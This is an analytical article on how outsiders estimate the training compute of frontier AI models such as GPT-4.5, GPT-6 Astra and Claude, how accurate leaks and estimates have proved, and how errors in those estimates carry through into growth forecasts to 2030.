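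The table shows what these assumptions imply at 35% utilization. The middle row uses the geometric mean of each range. The last column gives the utilization at which the same hardware would produce 6.4e25 FLOP, the figure for GPT-4.5 in Epoch AI's list of large models.

| H100s | Days | Cost of the run | FLOP at 35% utilization | Utilization needed for 6.4e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | $130 million at $1.50 an hour | 1.1e26 | 21% |
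| 63,000 | 122 | $390 million at $2.12 an hour | 2.3e26 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 165 | $1.2 billion at $3 an hour | 4.9e26 | 4.5% |

Even the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.7 times the listed figure, and the middle row gives 3.6 times. The estimates differ because Epoch AI imputed the listed figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, without using the Goodyear cluster. When it later estimated the cost, it started from the hardware because it had more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the total FLOP.

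Imputation probably gave too low a figure for GPT-4.5. Its reference curve came from relatively efficient models, so 6.4e25 is roughly what an efficient developer would have needed to reach the same scores. If OpenAI got less benefit than usual from making the model so large, the true compute would be higher. The figure is also 1.7 times the compute of the largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test, so the curve had to extend beyond the tested range. Progress in training methods can't explain the gap, since it would make an imputed figure for a newer model too high.

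OpenAI's prices also suggest a larger training total. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* gives launch prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times as much compute to train on the same amount of text, yet the listed training total for GPT-4.5 is only 1.7 times that for GPT-4o. Price is a loose guide to size, because a developer can charge more for a new model or to discourage use, but a tenfold price difference is hard to reconcile with such similar training totals.

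Epoch AI itself has described GPT-4.5 in ways that fit the hardware estimate better. It groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3 in the same list's note on Claude Opus 4, and it estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP. In a later article, it used $200 million as an illustrative cost of pretraining GPT-4.5. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, that would buy 1.2e26 FLOP.

The hardware estimate could be too high if the GPUs ran unusually slowly. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than before and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters, which makes it harder to keep all the chips busy. A utilization of 21% would then be believable, since Beam averaged 18%. But 6.4e25 would also require the smallest cluster and the shortest run, and the 10%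 utilization in the middle row would be very poor.

Tootoonchian's remark also complicates the GPU count. Counting the chips at Goodyear would miss some of the hardware if "several clusters" meant several sites, but the satellite estimate might cover everything if it meant several buildings in Goodyear.

A training total of 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP is therefore more credible than 6.4e25, and the best single estimate is about 2e26. The two methods differ by no more than the errors Epoch AI found when it tested imputation, where the 90% interval extended to a factor of five.

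### Where OpenAI's 2024 computing money went

The GPT-4.5 calculation was part of a larger attempt to work out how OpenAI spent its computing budget. Investor documents from September 2024, reported by The Information and The New York Times, listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing. The research figure was an accounting charge for costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion as the actual research spending in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the $5 billion for research and development.

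The documents were partly a forecast, because OpenAI wrote them before the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI checked that the totals were plausible given revenue of about $3.7 billion and reports of large losses. It combined training and research because it couldn't check how OpenAI had separated them.

Epoch AI's figure for final runs covers the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video generator Sora Turbo and the early reasoning models. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million. GPT-4.5 would account for most of that at the middle estimate of $390 million.

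The exact percentage is uncertain, but even high cost estimates imply that most of the R&D money went to things other than final training runs. If every model had cost the most that Epoch AI's ranges allow, at $3 an hour and 35% utilization, the final runs would have cost about $1.7 billion, or roughly a third of the R&D total. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the R&D total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would be even smaller.

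Some of the rest could have paid for models that OpenAI released after March 2025. The proportions may also have changed since 2024, because OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, according to *Epoch AI's Our latest work*.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's.

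The argument concerns post-training, everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to teach models to reason through post-training. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that these techniques allowed a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. The example is not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost.

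Epoch AI argued that OpenAI probably didn't apply the techniques to GPT-4.5 or an even larger model, though in principle it could have. Post-training requires many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Post-training a smaller model was quicker, and the result would also be cheaper to run.

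This is a persuasive account of why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller run, but it is weaker as evidence that OpenAI did, because Epoch AI gave no parameter count, cluster size or duration for GPT-5. The claim also covers only the final run. Including experiments, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's R&D computing budget was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

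Estimates also depend on which compute they count. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, an estimate could reasonably include part of GPT-4.5's compute in GPT-5's total, which might reverse the two models' ranking by compute.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Developers could increase post-training quickly while it was a tiny part of the compute budget, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and any further increase would require a larger training run overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

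### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company said the run took place at its Stargate site in Texas. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Post-training may have used a different number.

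The current estimate of Astra's compute is 9.4e26 FLOP, the highest for any model in Epoch AI's database. It is about four times the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 and 45 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Our World in Data took the estimate from the database and published it on 2 December 2026, without explaining how Epoch AI had calculated it.

The figure is at least compatible with the hardware. If the GPUs were GB200s, 100,000 of them would have the peak speed of 253,000 H100s. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, they would take:

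*9.4e26 ÷ (253,000 × 989.4 TFLOP/s × 35%) ≈ 124 days*

Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would halve the time to 62 days. On the web page *GPT 6*, a commentator quotes Sam Altman as saying on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was using its first site in Abilene, Texas, to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. The commentator took this to mean GPT-6. OpenAI released Astra 175 days later, on 3 September, so a four-month run would fit between those dates.

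Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar calculation for a hypothetical model, telling Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. If those GPUs are H100s, 100,000 GB200s would be enough. None of this independently confirms the 9.4e26 figure, because Epoch AI may have started from OpenAI's GPU count and assumed a similar duration.

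Nobody appears to have published an estimate for GPT-6.2. Its benchmark scores are public, and Epoch AI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on its combined index of AI capabilities. But a curve fitted to the non-reasoning models of 2024 can't give a credible compute estimate from those scores. It is also unclear whether OpenAI pretrained a new model for GPT-6.2 or continued training GPT-6 Astra. If it continued training GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2's total compute would be GPT-6 Astra's plus an unknown amount, even if the extra training used only a small fraction of the GPUs.

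## How often have leaks and outside estimates proved right?

Developers of closed models seldom publish enough to show whether an outside estimate was right. Anthropic came close on 4 December 2026, when two of its co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less, and that outsiders usually guess too high. Both men worked on the 2020 paper that derived the factor of 6 in the counting formula.

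McCandlish posted the figure on X, and Kaplan gave it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about how labs might slow AI development. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that labs adopt common limits on pretraining loss and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that better algorithms now contribute so much to progress that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in any single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

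### How far off the Claude estimates were

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training hardware on the forum LessWrong, was one of the few people who had published compute figures for the 2026 models. The day after the disclosure, he replied to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and recalled his guess of 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4.x models. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) had also given a figure of 1.3e27 FLOP for a model he took to be "probably Mythos 5". The newest Claude models in Epoch AI's list of large models date from 2025.

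| Model | Earlier estimate | Compared with 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 5.0e25 (Epoch AI) | half |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5e26 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 3e26 (Nesov) | 3 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3e27 (Nesov) | 13 times |

Nesov's guess for Opus was therefore at least three times too high for any 2026 Opus model under the line. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which he thought was about the best use of a fixed amount of compute for that kind of model:

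*6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP*

After the disclosure he lowered the size to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60:

*6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP*

Model size counts twice in the calculation, because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Reducing the size by less than a third therefore roughly halved the total, and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters halved it again.

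Nesov's hardware estimate changed less, falling from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers half as fast, so a quarter of the FLOP would still need half the GPUs. His figures are still guesses, and he chose the new ones to fit under Anthropic's threshold.

Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 had the same weakness. He assumed that the model took at most four times as much pretraining compute as Opus 4, so any error in the Opus figure would be multiplied too. In his reply to backslashN, he tried out a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5, a model he groups with Mythos. That is less than a quarter of his earlier figure for Mythos 5.

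Epoch AI did better in this comparison, though the test is indirect because Anthropic's statement covers models released in 2026 and Opus 4 came out in 2025. If later Opus models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and Opus 4 took no more than they did, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5e26 was at least 50% too high. But Epoch AI labelled the figure "Speculative" and gave a range of 5e25 to 2e26, the lower part of which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

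### What Anthropic left open

Kaplan and McCandlish gave no total for any individual model, so we know only the minimum size of the error. A model "considerably" below the line might have used 7e25 FLOP or 2e25.

They also said "most", and a majority of Anthropic's models could include every small one while several of the largest exceed 1e26. Both men said, though, that some of the models below 1e26 did push the frontier of capabilities. Nesov reads the statement as compatible with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, being above 1e26. If he is right, his estimate of 1.3e27 for Mythos 5 remains untested.

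backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, but at least two other parts of the accounting are unclear. A developer can continue pretraining an older model and release the result under a new name, as Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI do, or use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. In either case, the released model's total might or might not include the other model's compute. Number formats add a smaller uncertainty. If Anthropic counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, Nesov's original guess would fall to 1.5e26, which is still too high.

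The source has about the best access possible, but Anthropic has reasons to publish a low number: it makes the company look efficient and supports Kaplan's case that compute is a poor measure of capability. However, 机器之心 points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP to define frontier models, and that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 1e25. A company hoping to escape the rules would not ask for a threshold that covers more of its own models. The statement is probably true as worded.

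People began misstating Anthropic's claim within a day. backslashN applied the figure to Anthropic's "frontier models", and Nesov pointed out that it concerned "Most of the Claude models we released this year". Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concluded that outsiders had long overestimated what "the biggest models" cost to train, though Anthropic had made no claim about its biggest models or about cost.

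Among the first reactions, backslashN feared that proposals for international agreements would fail if they relied on monitoring the largest clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and the methods that arrived in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 1e26 FLOP.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to OpenAI

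OpenAI has made no comparable statement, but its disclosures suggest larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, enough to reach 1e26 FLOP in about a month even at low utilization, so it almost certainly exceeded that threshold, which most Claude models did not. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low totals to algorithmic progress, but OpenAI may not have made the same progress or used the saved compute in the same way.

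OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves can't settle how large their training runs were, because larger runs, better methods and better data can all lower the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an article for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a held-out part of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened. Its loss was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Faisal notes that the two companies' loss levels can't be compared, because each company measured loss on its own data in its own units.

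The numbers are more useful for comparing models from the same company. 机器之心 reports that on OpenAI's curve, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, o3 has 0.902, and GPT-4.5 has 0.876. The order is different on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 137, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Inferring pretraining compute from those scores would put o3 above GPT-4.5, although o3's pretraining loss is closer to GPT-4o's. Epoch AI was therefore right to refuse to impute compute for the reasoning models.

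The same data cast more doubt on the low estimate for GPT-4.5. The gap in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o is 0.028, which equals about 15 months of progress at the 2022–2025 rate, yet OpenAI released the two models nine months apart. Epoch AI's figures, imputed from benchmark scores, give GPT-4.5 only 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Better data could explain part of the gap in loss, but a larger increase in compute is the more natural explanation. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* put GPT-4.5 at about 3e26 FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure and well inside the range that the hardware suggests. Outsiders may therefore have underestimated the compute for at least one OpenAI model, the opposite of Anthropic's complaint.

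One outside estimate for GPT-5.5 may have been too high. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggested that the model may have taken 1.3e27 FLOP to train. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, but Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.4e26 FLOP, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

The losses also offer some support for Epoch AI's figures for older Claude models. Epoch estimates 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on benchmark scores, and 3.4e25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's remarks on cost. The two models have equal losses, as one would expect if they shared most of their pretraining. That supports the ratio between the estimates, but both could be too high or too low by the same factor.

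### Older claims

The best-known false number about GPT-4 came from outside OpenAI. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that he had learned from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. A chart comparing that number with GPT-3's 175 billion spread widely before the release. Altman flatly dismissed it when an interviewer asked him about it in January 2023.

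OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's true size. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, the rumoured 100 trillion was about 55 times too high. The rumour would also have been hard to reconcile with any affordable training run. With 100 trillion parameters all active, the leaked total of 2.15e25 FLOP would have been enough for only 36 billion training tokens, about an eighth of what GPT-3 processed. Feldman was promoting a system that Cerebras said could handle models of up to 120 trillion parameters, so his company had a commercial interest in GPT-4 being enormous.

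In October 2023 Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, most of them Microsoft researchers, published *CodeFusion*, a paper about generating computer code. It listed GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then inside the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. Many readers took this for an accidental disclosure, since Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. The number also looked plausible because OpenAI charged a tenth as much for GPT-3.5-turbo as for text-davinci-003. The researchers soon withdrew the paper, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had taken the number from a Forbes article. The paper is therefore not evidence for the figure, though the true size might still be close to 20 billion.

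Two GPU counts for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, seemed to conflict, but one was for a single training run and the other was for all the GPUs the company was said to have. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. A month later Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Many people treated his figure as proof that DeepSeek had lied about its training run.

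The published details support the figure of 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters. The counting formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP, which over those GPU-hours is 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. At that speed, 2,048 GPUs would need 54 days and 50,000 would need just over two. DeepSeek had also released the weights, so anyone could check the number of parameters.

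SemiAnalysis gave a more careful version of the larger number. It believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs: roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the fleet would have had the computing power of around 24,500 H100s, about half of what Wang's version implied. Nobody has confirmed the fleet's size. A fleet that large would still be consistent with DeepSeek using 2,048 GPUs for one run, and DeepSeek said its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

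SemiAnalysis seems to have been less accurate about Anthropic. In December 2024 it wrote that the company had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, had used it to help improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the following month that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive ...", as quoted in Epoch AI's entry for the model. He didn't distinguish between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released by then, but his denial is broad and he was in a position to know. This matters for GPT-4 because the most detailed figures for that model also come from SemiAnalysis.

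Outsiders have also been right. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and a year later OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest run. That was a fairly safe prediction, and it only ranked two models. Predicting the total compute to within a factor of two would have been much more impressive, but OpenAI published no total to check it against.

### Judging a new figure

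Readers can start judging a new number by asking whether its source was in a position to know it. Employers and job titles are a poor guide to that. The *CodeFusion* researchers, for example, worked for OpenAI's main supplier of computing and still had to rely on a magazine.

A source's motive can suggest the likely direction of any error. Feldman gained from a high number, while a low one made DeepSeek's engineers look frugal. DeepSeek also had a legal reason not to discuss any H100s, since US export rules barred Nvidia from selling them in China. Neither motive proves that a figure is false, and DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 is consistent with the arithmetic.

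Figures that fit together are weaker evidence when the person who published them could have calculated them to fit, as SemiAnalysis may have done for GPT-4. Details that can't be calculated from other figures are better evidence. Reflection AI's account of Beam includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else, and eight spare GPUs in every rack. An outsider inventing a plausible account would be unlikely to think of either. People can invent such details too, but each one gives others something more to check.

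Several reports of the same number may have one origin. Kaplan and McCandlish count as a single source because both rely on Anthropic's records, and the articles that repeated their figure are not further evidence for it. The Microsoft table and the Forbes article were likewise one claim. Putting the reports in date order helps show what each writer could have read. A later report confirms the number only if its writer had another way to learn it.

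The last check is whether the number describes a single training run, a cluster or a company's whole fleet. For DeepSeek the difference is a factor of 24. Forecasts can be misread in the same way. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is less than a quarter of Nesov's figure. Nesov was describing what the site could do, so the figure was too high as a prediction for the next model.

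### The claims nobody checks

These cases can't be turned into a success rate. Suppose outsiders publish 100 figures, developers later reveal enough to check ten, and eight of those prove right. The rate among the checked figures is 80%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

Developers also choose what to reveal, which biases the sample. Anthropic disclosed low totals when they supported a policy argument, and DeepSeek disclosed its cluster size when a small cluster made its work look impressive. Such disclosures tend to show that outside estimates were too high. OpenAI gave a number for GPT-6 Astra when a large one was good publicity, and disclosures of that kind are more likely to show that estimates were too low. Developers have no comparable reason to announce that a model of ordinary size used about as much compute as everyone thought.

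Selective memory also distorts the record, because people remember leaks that seem to have come true and absurd figures like 100 trillion parameters, but forget the many figures in between. People now treat the GPT-4 leak as confirmed, although OpenAI has never confirmed it. Morgan Stanley's note about 25,000 GPUs is remembered as an early report of the right number, but few people recall that the bank was describing GPT-5.

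Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation avoids part of this problem, because the group checked its method against every model in a set and published the misses. When it hid all three Llama 3 models, it estimated the smallest at half its true compute and the middle one at three times its true compute. But the set could only contain models whose compute is known, and those come mostly from developers that publish their weights, unlike the models people most want to know about. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It rates nine estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from those three companies.

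Outside inspectors may not change this soon. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't check the underlying numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since committed to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心. Such evaluators could quickly check a public estimate against the real total, but they could publish the result only if the companies let them.

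## How do the estimates enter forecasts, and what if the estimates are wrong?

Forecasters usually combine compute estimates in a database, fit a growth rate and extend the trend into the future. A wrong estimate can therefore affect a prediction about 2030, but how much depends on whether other estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### From a database entry to a forecast

Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, using secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. It dates models by their release, so on a chart of training compute over time, GPT-4 is one dot at March 2023.

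Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for the largest models since 2018, which assumes that compute multiplies by the same factor every year. The fitted factor is 4.17, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 3.74 to 4.62. Separate fits show the number of chips multiplying by 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. The product of these three factors is only 3.6, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. For the models where it does, the combined factor is 4.27 a year.

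Other samples from the same database give slightly different rates. Our World in Data reports growth of 4.3 times a year since 2010 for all notable models. Epoch AI gives about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The usual shorthand is "4 to 5 times a year".

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Epoch noted that such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4.

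*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. It expects 103 to 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 1e26. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecasting model to Epoch AI's database and used two growth rates for compute, 6.3 and 3.4 times a year. Over four years, the faster rate produces about 12 times as much compute as the slower one.

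### How much of the data developers disclosed

Developers disclosed the inputs for only about a quarter of the largest models. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP and gives a reason for including each one. The table groups the models by the main evidence.

| Basis of the figure | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter and token counts, or a published total | 8 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
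| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Secondhand reports of hardware | 1 | GPT-4 |
| Cost, public statements, or comparison with another model | 7 | Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| No figure, only a judgement that the model passed 1e25 | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

GPT-4 is the only one of the 33 entries that depends mainly on a leak, but it matters more than a typical entry because people use it as a unit for describing other models.

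Models without a compute figure can't affect a fitted trend. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have none, including many of the newest leading ones. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had a compute figure. Including the rest would raise the projected number of new models in 2030 from 140 to 155, a small change compared with the differences between Epoch AI's scenarios. This suggests the gaps have little effect on the projected number of models, but they could still distort projections of the largest models' size if those are the models without figures.

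### What one wrong figure can do

The effect of an error is easiest to see in a trend drawn through just two models. GPT-3 took 3.14e23 FLOP and came out in May 2020, about 2.8 years before GPT-4. The annual growth between them is:

*(2.1e25 ÷ 3.14e23)^(1/2.8) ≈ 4.5*

The table shows how large a training run the trend would predict for March 2030 if the GPT-4 figure were three times too high or too low.

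| True compute of GPT-4 | Growth per year | Trend in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0e24 FLOP (estimate three times too high) | 3.0 times | 1.6e28 FLOP |
| 2.1e25 FLOP (estimate correct) | 4.5 times | 7.7e29 FLOP |
| 6.3e25 FLOP (estimate three times too low) | 6.6 times | 3.6e31 FLOP |

A threefold error in 2023 becomes a 47-fold error by 2030. The error counts twice because GPT-4 sets both the slope of the line and the projection's starting point. The last row isn't physically plausible, since it is seven times the largest run that chip production could support by 2030, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study.

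The evidence on GPT-4 suggests an error smaller than a factor of three in either direction. If its training compute was in the more likely range of 1.5e25 to 5e25 FLOP, growth would be between 4.0 and 6.1 times a year. That range is still wide, because forecasters compound the rate over several years.

### Why more data doesn't always help

An error in one estimate matters much less when the growth rate is fitted to many models. Suppose a researcher fits a trend to six models a year over eight years and finds growth of 4.5 times a year. If the estimate for the last model is three times too high, correcting it lowers the rate to 4.4. If all 48 estimates are typically off by a factor of three, but the errors are independent and in random directions, most of them cancel and the fitted rate will usually be within about 7% of the true one.

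Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the estimates for the last two years are all three times too high, the true growth rate is 3.9 instead of 4.5, and collecting more estimates of the same kind would not correct the error. If every estimate is three times too high, the growth rate is right but the whole trend line is too high.

There are good reasons to expect the estimates to share errors. Benchmark imputation tends to produce figures that are too high for newer models, and Anthropic says outsiders' guesses for its own models are usually too high. But the imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low, so the errors are not all overestimates.

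Choosing models by their estimated compute can add another bias. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. Models whose compute is overestimated are therefore more likely to be included than models whose compute is underestimated. This mattered little when developers published their figures, but the errors have grown as developers have become more secretive, and the bias could make recent growth in compute look faster than it was.

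Epoch AI's range of 3.74 to 4.62 doesn't account for these problems. The group drew 500 random samples from its list of models and fitted the trend to each, which shows how much the result depends on which models are in the list. But a biased estimate is equally biased in every sample that contains it. Epoch AI also got much the same growth rate when it used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, and when it started in different years, but those checks reuse the same estimates.

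A long-term fit can also hide a recent slowdown. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI puts at 9.4e26 FLOP, OpenAI's training compute grew an estimated 3.0 times a year. Across all developers, the highest estimate only doubled in the 19 months between Grok-3 and Astra. Growth may really have slowed, or some models without estimates may be larger. A threefold error in Astra's total, in either direction, would put OpenAI's growth since GPT-4 as low as 2.2 or as high as 4.1 times a year, so the estimates can't show whether growth has slowed.

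### How an error moves dates

If the growth rate is right but the level is wrong, the forecast gives the right events at the wrong times. Compute that grows by a factor *g* each year takes *t* years to grow by *gᵗ*. The time needed to make up an error is therefore the *t* for which *gᵗ* equals the error:

*shift in years = ln(error) ÷ ln(growth per year)*

If today's estimates are three times too high and compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the frontier will reach any given amount of compute 1.10 ÷ 1.50 years, or about nine months, later than forecast. The table gives the shift for some of the errors that Epoch AI reports for its own estimates.

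| Error in the level | Shift at 4.5 times a year | Shift at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (average error of imputation) | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 14 months |
| 5 times (upper end of imputation's 90% interval) | 13 months | 21 months |
| 31 times (limit for a "Speculative" estimate) | 27 months | 45 months |

Rapid growth makes forecasts of dates surprisingly tolerant of bad data. The same error matters more if growth slows down.

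A model's date can matter as much as its compute. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the group uses release dates because it often doesn't know when training began. GPT-4 finished training seven months before its release. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, it grows 2.4 times in seven months, so using the release date shifts the trend's level about as much as an average imputation error does. Sevilla thought the models companies were testing internally could be two or even four times as large as the public ones.

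Estimates also affect how people judge old forecasts. Filan recalled a story that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote around 2021, in which the largest model of 2024 took 5e25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra was also 5e25. But Sevilla said in the same interview that the Gemini estimate could be off by a factor of five, so the match can't show that Kokotajlo's forecast was right to within a year, though it may have been very good.

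Nesov's correction to one estimate carried over into a forecast. After Anthropic's disclosure, he cut his estimate for the Opus 4.x models to about a quarter of its earlier value. In the same reply to backslashN, he also lowered his forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, a fourfold cut equals 11 months of growth. Part of the cut to the forecast may only reflect a change of units, because the old figure was in 8-bit operations and the new one is in 16-bit operations.

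### Which parts of the 2030 study depend on GPT-4

Epoch AI's conclusion that a 2e29 FLOP training run is feasible would hold even if the GPT-4 figure were far off. It is based on limits set by electricity, chip production, data and communication delays, none of which depends on what OpenAI did in 2022.

The electricity calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta disclosed it had trained on 16,000 H100s. These needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a company could get more by spreading a run over several sites.

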